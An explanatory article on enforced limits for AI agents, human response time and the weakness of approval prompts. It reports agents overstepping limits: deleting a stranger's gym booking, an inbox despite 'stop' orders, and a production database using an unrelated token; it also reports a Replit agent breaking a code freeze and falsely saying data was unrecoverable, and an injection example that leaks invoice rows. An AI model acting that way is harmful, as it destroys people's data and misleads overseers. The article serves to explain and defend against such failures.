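# Technically enforced limits on AI agents that act faster than people can intervene

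## What is a technically enforced boundary?

An AI agent is a large language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, such as programs that search the web, query a database, send an email or pay an invoice. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, and can go through many such rounds with nobody watching. A technically enforced boundary, or enforced limit, is a restriction that a system outside the model applies to those actions, so that it holds whatever the model decides. For example, a bank enforces a limit if it rejects every transfer above $1,000 from a certain account. Asking the agent in its prompt to keep transfers under $1,000 is an instruction, which holds only if the model follows it.

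Engineers worked out most of the theory behind these boundaries in the 1960s and 1970s, for shared mainframes on which one user's program might read or damage another user's files. It applies to AI agents with surprisingly little change.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent is about to refund $40 on order 17. The model cannot move money itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a structured text request that names a tool (say, "refund order") and gives the details the tool needs (order 17, $40). No money has moved at this point.

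The program that runs the agent, often called the host, reads the text. It has a list of the available tools and usually holds the credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of authority to act. The host sends the request to the service that can carry it out, in this case the shop's payment provider. The service makes the refund and returns a result, which the host passes to the model as more text.

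Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In the current version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a unique name and a machine-readable description, and the model chooses when to use it.

Along this path there are four places where something can refuse the refund:

1. The host can leave the refund tool off the list. A call to a tool that isn't there produces an error and nothing else.
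2. The host can hold the call and show a person an approval prompt. The Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.
3. A policy check can sit between the host and the service. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* is a specification for one: it intercepts every tool call, compares it with lists of allowed and denied tools, and limits how often each agent may call.
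4. The service can refuse. It can test whether the credential is valid and covers refunds, whether order 17 belongs to this shop, whether the customer paid at least $40, and how many refunds the same credential has already made this hour.

Once the service has acted, refusal is no longer possible and only repair is left.

Checks in the four places differ a good deal in strength. A check in the host covers only the calls that go through the host. If the agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer where the credential sits in a readable file, it can send its own request straight to the service, bypassing the first three checks. Every route ends at the service, so the check there still applies. Web developers have long followed the rule that the server must check access, because anyone can build their own client.

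Under the security section of the Model Context Protocol (2025), servers "MUST" validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, while clients, on the host's side, "SHOULD" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. In technical standards, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation. But even a written requirement is only an instruction to programmers. The Model Context Protocol (2025) states that it "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and a server with no access control can still exchange messages with an agent.

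### The gym-booking case

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who runs an AI document company in Melbourne, asked an agent to get him into a pilates class that was often overbooked. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people direct an agent from a chat app, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to a BBC report reprinted as SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The Australian broadcaster ABC first published the story on 10 August. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was also fourth on a waitlist, asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the place of the stranger who was first, which moved Bird to third. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

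The gym's system had an API, an interface that other programs can use, with separate operations for making a reservation, joining a waitlist and cancelling. According to the agent's message to Bird, which appears in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the server returned "403 Forbidden", the standard web code for a refusal, for attempts to make a reservation or join a waitlist in someone else's name. The cancel operation had no such check, so the agent could take the stranger off the list but could not put them back.

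The limit on advance booking failed in a similar way. The website showed it to members, but the underlying system did not enforce it, as IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reported. A program calling the API could therefore bypass the limit. A commentary in SC Media describes the equivalent in a brokerage, where the trading screen displays a cap on order size that the server never applies.

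Security specialists call the missing cancellation check broken object-level authorization, where an "object" is a single record, such as one reservation. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it is the top risk on the list of API weaknesses kept by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software flaws. The fix is to check that the user making the request owns the reservation. As early as 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* began its account of access control with the question of which airline staff may cancel whose seats.

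An instruction could quite possibly have saved the stranger's place. The Next Web reports that the technology writer Graham Barlow now ends every agent prompt with a line telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. A model may well obey that line, but nobody can count on it. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and that "the model is never the control". Their guidance, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, is that an agent should not be able to pull up a record that the person it acts for cannot pull up through the normal application.

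The evidence for the gym case is thinner than the coverage suggests, because it rests on Bird's own account and the messages he received. He has since deleted his blog post and declined to talk to the BBC, and the booking company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. The Next Web reports that the first cancellation came before Bird asked for anything, while the BBC puts it after his question about the waitlist. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had in effect requested the breach, since no legitimate feature could do what he wanted. These disputes matter much less for the boundary than for deciding whom to blame. A server that compared the user making the request with the user who held the booking would have refused the cancellation whichever account is right, and would have refused Bird too if he had typed the request himself.

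### Four kinds of limit

Enforced limits restrict which operations an agent may perform, which resources it may perform them on, how much value it may move, and how often it may act.

An agent's credential might limit operations by allowing it only to read orders and issue refunds, so that a call to delete a customer's account fails. It might also limit resources by allowing refunds only on orders from one shop, even if the payment provider serves thousands. The gym lacked a limit on resources, which would have let members cancel their own bookings but no one else's. The software company PocketOS lost a database to an agent whose credential allowed far more than its task required. Operations and resources together make up a credential's scope, which can be shown in a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in each cell.

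A limit on value might be $50 per refund, and a limit on speed might be ten refunds a minute. A program can enforce the value limit by looking at one call, but to enforce the speed limit it needs a running count, kept where the agent cannot reset it. The value limit alone would allow a thousand $40 refunds, totaling $40,000. Adding the speed limit caps refunds at $500 a minute, and adding a cumulative limit of $1,000 a day stops them for the day after two minutes at that rate.

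### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force convened a panel to work out how people with different security clearances could share the same computers. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concentrated on the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who can run programs of their own choosing. Locks and guards don't stop such a person, who already has access. An AI agent is in much the same position, even if it isn't malicious, because it has a valid credential and can compose requests that no one foresaw.

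Anderson proposed the reference monitor. A "reference" is any attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and the monitor checks each one against a list of what the program's user is authorised to do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea.

A technically enforced boundary must be tamper-proof, meaning the programs it restricts cannot alter it. A spending limit in a settings file that the agent can edit does not meet this requirement.

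The check must always be invoked. The gym's server checked ownership on two operations but not on a third, and that omission was enough to defeat the boundary. Anderson allowed for exemptions, but any exempt program becomes part of the security machinery and must be as tamper-proof and as thoroughly tested as the rest.

It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson had little faith in testing by attack alone. If a "tiger team" of hired intruders failed to break into a system, its security would still be unknown, and no known team had failed when he wrote.

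The report applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it did not meet the requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. Programs called on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system did not qualify as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and intruders had repeatedly got through it.

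A second language model that reads each tool call and blocks suspicious ones may catch a great deal, but it is too large for anyone to verify in Anderson's sense. By contrast, an engineer needs only a few minutes to read a short program that compares two user names.

Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the requirement that the check always run into the principle of complete mediation, which says that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If an administrator withdraws an agent's permission at ten o'clock but the policy check still uses a result stored at nine, the agent keeps its access.

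Identification is the harder of the two with agents. Anderson assumed that the system could identify every user. A service that receives a tool call can often identify the caller only by its credential, which the agent and its owner may share.

A monitor also enforces whatever list it receives, so even a flawless monitor stops nothing if the list permits everything. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, covers what belongs on the list: every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They justified it mainly on the grounds that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and what happened at the gym can fairly be described as one.

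### Default deny and failing closed

No list covers everything, so the system needs a rule for actions that nobody thought about. Under default deny, it refuses anything the list does not allow. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a user soon complains if a programmer forgets to permit something legitimate. If the system instead allows anything that isn't forbidden, a programmer can forget to forbid something dangerous and everything will still appear to work.

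In the gym example, default deny would have blocked everyone from using a cancel operation that had no rule about who may use it. Members would have found the cancel button broken on the first day, and a developer would have had to write the missing rule. Default deny doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one, and the developer might still have allowed any member to cancel any reservation. Rittenhouse and Johnson still consider default deny the most important pattern for securing agents when a policy check applies it to each tool call, and they name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as tools for writing and running the rules.

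Checks can also break, for example when the machine running the policy check crashes or the permissions database stops responding while tool calls keep arriving. A check fails closed if it refuses those calls and fails open if it lets them through. Which one happens often depends on the program's default. If the program starts from "refuse" and switches to "allow" only after every test has succeeded, a crash halfway through leaves the call refused. If it starts from "allow" and looks for reasons to object, a crash can let the call through. The host matters too, because even a check designed to fail closed will fail open if the host stops waiting for it and sends the call anyway.

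Failing closed means that the refund agent stops when the check goes down, so customers wait, and anyone who can crash the check can stop the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder counted an intruder keeping legitimate users out as a security violation in its own right. But the agent doesn't have to stop completely. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates a safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through but people inside can use to leave in an emergency. Similarly, a refund service could let the agent keep looking up orders while the check is down but pay out nothing until it is back.

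## Why can an agent do harm before a person can stop it?

Enforced limits would matter much less if someone could always step in when an agent went wrong. A person's ability to do so depends on the response time, which is the time they need to detect a problem, decide what to do and make the agent stop. It starts at the first harmful action, which may come well before the first alert, and ends when no more of the agent's actions can take effect.

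### Detecting, deciding and stopping

People tend to notice an agent's mistakes late because they aren't watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works on its own before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median is about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches have grown. In early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes; the equivalent figure the previous autumn was under 25 minutes. A user who checks only when the agent stops could take more than 45 minutes to learn of a mistake. Some people watch more closely, and experienced users interrupt about 9% of the time, but mostly for ordinary reasons, such as to supply missing information or because the agent is slow.

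A person needs time to decide whether to stop an agent, because a burst of activity can be legitimate. Someone who sees 300 refunds in a minute has to work out whether the agent is malfunctioning or the shop has just recalled a product, and halting the agent would also interrupt any work it is doing correctly. After deciding to stop it, the person may still have to find the right machine, withdraw a credential, or wait while a service processes requests the agent has already sent.

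When an agent repeats a harmful action, the cost of these delays is simple to work out:

loss = actions per second × value per action × response time

Suppose an agent sends 5 payments of $20 every second, all of them wrong. A person needs 4 minutes to notice, 1 minute to decide what to do and 1 minute to stop the agent. In those 6 minutes, the agent sends 1,800 payments worth $36,000.

| Phase | Time | Payments sent | Loss |
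|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 4 minutes | 1,200 | $24,000 |
| Deciding | 1 minute | 300 | $6,000 |
| Stopping | 1 minute | 300 | $6,000 |
| Total | 6 minutes | 1,800 | $36,000 |

In this example, a stop button that works instantly saves only $6,000, because most of the money is lost before anyone notices the problem. Halving the detection time saves $12,000. Even a person who completes the whole response in 30 seconds loses $3,000. Slowing the agent to one payment every ten seconds reduces the loss far more, to $720 for the same six-minute response.

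The formula assumes a steady rate, and it should count only harmful actions. If one payment in fifty is wrong, the agent sends one bad payment every ten seconds, so six minutes costs $720. But a fault like that is harder to spot. If someone notices it only in a review at the end of an eight-hour day, the agent has by then sent 2,880 bad payments worth $57,600, more than the obvious fault cost.

Software without AI can also do harm before a person can stop it. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because faulty software kept sending orders.

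An agent can also destroy everything within its reach before anyone responds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's allegation, made in September 2026, that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. A person with a six-minute response time would have arrived more than four minutes after the last deletion. The speed, about 468 files a second, suggests that one command worked through a whole folder, rather than that the model made tens of thousands of separate choices. If so, a limit on tool calls per minute would have counted the whole episode as one call. The allegation comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

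### The inbox that a phone could not save

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, noticed that her AI agent was deleting emails and quickly decided to stop it, but could not. She was running OpenClaw, the same program as in the gym case, on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and directing it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway.

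The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and described the attached screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Throughout, the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes on it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

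Yue took about a minute to go from asking a question to giving an order, and the order had no effect for at least another minute. OpenClaw has a stop command. Another user told her afterwards that the single word "stop" aborts the current task, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) notes that she tried several variations but never that word alone. The program itself recognises "stop" when it is sent alone, while a longer message presumably goes to the model as another instruction. Killing the processes worked regardless of how the model interpreted her messages, but she had to be in the same room as the computer to do it.

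Yue blamed the original lapse on compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the program running the agent replaces older material with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and by her account the summary left out the instruction not to act. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She also said that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she had not fully worked out what went wrong.

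All of this comes from Yue's own posts. TechCrunch's report, *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, says the outlet could not verify what happened to the inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" the emails. Some of them may well have survived, since a comment in the screenshot refers to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

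### When the first action is the whole loss

If Yue had reached the computer sooner, she would presumably have saved some email. But responding faster after a single irreversible action doesn't reduce the harm. If an agent wires $36,000 to a fraudster in one payment that the bank cannot recall, the loss is $36,000 whether a person notices in six minutes or six seconds. A person can help only by intervening before the action takes effect or by finding some way to reverse it.

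The best-documented example happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the following sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

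The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. For that it needed a token that Railway would accept, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

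The agent then used the token to send Railway a single "volumeDelete" request, which Railway's server carried out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so deleting the volume deleted both. Crane says it took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, through a public post on X within ten minutes. That was quick, but ten minutes is more than sixty times as long as the deletion took. Even a person watching the screen would hardly have done better, because a single request triggered the entire deletion and Railway's interface had no way to undo it.

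One of the agent's instructions, which Crane quotes, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. This reply made most of the headlines, but it is poor evidence of the cause. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation.

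Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the central point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab prints the same request and confirms that the server carried it out at once. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program that sent the request directly. Another customer had already lost a volume this way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about that deletion, which happened on 13 April, a member of staff explains that the 48-hour window applies only to the website.

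Crane writes that all of Railway's tokens carry full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones were available but the company's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

### What PocketOS lost, and when

The deletion almost certainly happened on 24 April, although some coverage points to 25 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, describes Sunday 26 April as the day after the incident. But Leib also dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April, and in that post Crane says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before it. Live Science also gives 24 April.

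Reports conflict more seriously over how much data was lost. Crane first wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old and that PocketOS had restored from it. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* accordingly reports that the company could not fully recover the last few months. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an OECD incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, still records "significant data loss".

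However, Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Cooper told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. These later statements deserve more weight because Crane had already contacted lawyers by then and had little reason to exaggerate Railway's success.

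Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of fire or hardware failure, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Everyone had thought the deletion was irreversible, and Crane did not learn that it could be undone for more than 30 hours. In the meantime, people turned up on Saturday morning to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. This part of the harm did grow with time, but it depended on how quickly Railway could repair the damage, since the agent had long since finished.

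### Replit's code freeze

Nine months earlier Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, had a similar experience with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. An engineering team can enforce a freeze by setting its systems to block changes, but Lemkin's was an instruction to the agent. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the instruction, in a text file called replit.md, was to make no changes without explicit permission.

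The agent ran a database command anyway and wiped live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, by the count it gave Lemkin (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). He doesn't seem to have been watching, because he wondered in a post whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now" (quoted in The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data*, 2025).

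The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried the rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, and it worked. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. A person who believes such an answer may give up on recoverable data, so the agent that caused the damage is an unreliable source on whether it can be repaired.

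Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July. He posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in tools like Replit, and said the agent broke the new freeze seconds later.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company responded in part by automatically separating the development database, where the agent works, from the production database. Unlike the freeze, this separation is an enforced limit, because an agent with no credential for the production database cannot reach the customer records.

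### How often does this happen?

The PocketOS and Replit cases show that an agent can do harm before a person can stop it. In each, the company whose system carried out the deletion confirmed the main facts of an angry customer's account. But cases like these can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because both the number of harmful actions and the total number of actions are missing.

Public reports are a poor way to count harmful cases. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while a company that quietly restores a backup has no reason to tell anyone. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a security company that sells products for controlling AI agents, lists 188 cases of damage without an attacker. New cases keep appearing, such as the loss of a television season's finished edit, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks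 before release*. It is impossible to say whether 188 is a lot without knowing how many agents were at work and for how long.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible. It also estimated that 73% of the calls involved a person in some way. The 0.8% is not a harm rate, because most of the irreversible actions were probably harmless. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. The figures also come from one company's customers, and Anthropic had its own model classify the calls because privacy rules prevented its staff from reading them. The PocketOS case shows how hard it is to classify an action as irreversible, since Railway's documentation described the operation as permanent and Railway then recovered the data.

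Even a very low rate of destructive errors could matter for a firm that runs many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one tool call in a million destroys something important. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would do this about once every three years. A firm with 100 such agents could expect such a loss about every ten days.

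## Why is asking a person to approve each action not enough?

Approval prompts deal with slow human reactions by making the agent wait until a person answers. If the deletion request at PocketOS had required approval, the company would have kept its database, provided that the person read the prompt and refused. But in experiments published in 2026, people allowed a large share of the harmful actions they were supposed to catch.

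### How approval prompts work

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026 and found approval prompts in 15 of them. Most of the 15 ask a person to approve a single command or call to an outside service. Some coding agents also show a diff, the lines of a file that would change. One coding agent, Devin, asks a person to approve a plan at the start and the finished code at the end.

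Depending on the product and the button a person clicks, an approval may cover one command, every later use of that command, or everything the agent does until the session ends. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" buttons are the most common way to reduce the number of prompts and have the worst long-term effect on security. Each click adds to what the agent may do without asking, and only two products had any way to narrow the permissions again.

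Products also differ in when they ask for approval. The most cautious setting asks before every action. OpenAI's Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and asks only when the agent tries to act outside it. Anthropic reported that a similar arrangement cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Other products ask only about commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, or that a program rates as risky.

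Approval prompts often give the person little information. Many show only the raw command, and some don't show even that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt does not show that code.

### The cost in time and attention

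In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a conventional approval prompt. At that pace, a hundred prompts take about 27 minutes, and the agent sits idle whenever the person is away. For a business, the reviewers can also cost more than the AI. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while model usage made up 20% to 25%.

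Many people respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. New users let every action be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, while experienced users do so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

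Problems with human review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to make a sensible decision (some reports involved both).

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes with answering prompt after prompt, and it is easy to mistake for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, argues that someone who keeps approving the same kind of action may be acting from habit, tiredness or a need to keep work moving. Wang and colleagues suggest training a model on a person's past approvals to predict future ones, but if the person approved actions without reading the prompts, the model will learn to approve similar actions.

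### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command, when it announced that Claude Code would use "auto mode" by default. In this mode, most approval prompts are replaced by a classifier, an automatic check run by a model that allows or blocks each tool call.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

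The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 and still let 110 through.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

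Developers probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work, because deleting a folder is more alarming in a project they have spent a year on than in a practice environment built for a study. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it makes the product and was defending a change to it. The experiment did not report how often people and the classifier stopped harmless commands. A full comparison needs those rates, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

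Still, these flaws would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if people were four times as careful with their own projects, they would block about 54%, well short of the classifier's 89%. Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that the classifier missed 11%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

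### When people do better

People caught far more in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study without company funding, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of them harmful, and the 20 who saw conventional prompts refused 45% of the harmful ones.

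The difference may well come from how often harmful requests appeared. They made up half of the prompts in Hossain's experiment and more than a third in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Someone who has just refused a harmful request has reason to examine the next one closely. Real agents seldom ask to do something disastrous, so in this respect Anthropic's experiment is closest to ordinary use. The tasks also differed. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, 88% of those asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

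Seeing fewer prompts did not by itself make people more careful. Yan had another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet these participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than that group. The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared, but the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts won't be enough.

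Hossain and colleagues examined what approval prompts leave out. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier, and a prompt about a single step doesn't show that.

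The experiment compared four prompts, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
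| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better prompts more than halved the harmful approvals but doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the estimate is 8 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 20 fewer to 4 more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one in four harmful requests, in sessions where half of the requests were harmful.

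### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans.

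The figures suggest that people have opinions about plans but few about individual commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted and easily change it before work begins. Judging a command takes technical knowledge and often requires remembering what the agent did earlier. Human judgment is therefore likely to be more useful for deciding what an agent should do than for checking each step.

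However, an approved plan is only an instruction unless some system enforces it. At PocketOS, a plan written beforehand would probably not have covered the problem that led the agent to delete the database.

### Watching instead of approving

A person can also let the agent run and watch for trouble. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explains why this fails. It cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automatic alarms should therefore do the watching for rare faults. Plant managers had traditionally made operators write readings in a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In much the same way, a person can click "approve" without reading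 the command.

Even a person who paid perfect attention could not check each decision as it happens, because engineers install automatic control to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable in general. Bainbridge called monitoring of this kind "an impossible task" and argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the process.

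Unlike the control systems of 1983, an AI agent can describe its steps in words. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using an agent that operates a web browser. In their first study, participants worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with the display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The display also made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

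Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed a fault that made a check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

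Often nobody is watching the agent. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while it worked. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically run a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. Checking afterwards may be good enough for a draft report, but it is too late for a payment that the bank cannot recall.

### Can approval be made stronger?

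Supporters of human approval accept much of this evidence but blame the prompts' design. Wang and colleagues compare these prompts to browser warnings about unsafe websites, which most people once ignored. People took more notice after researchers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic.

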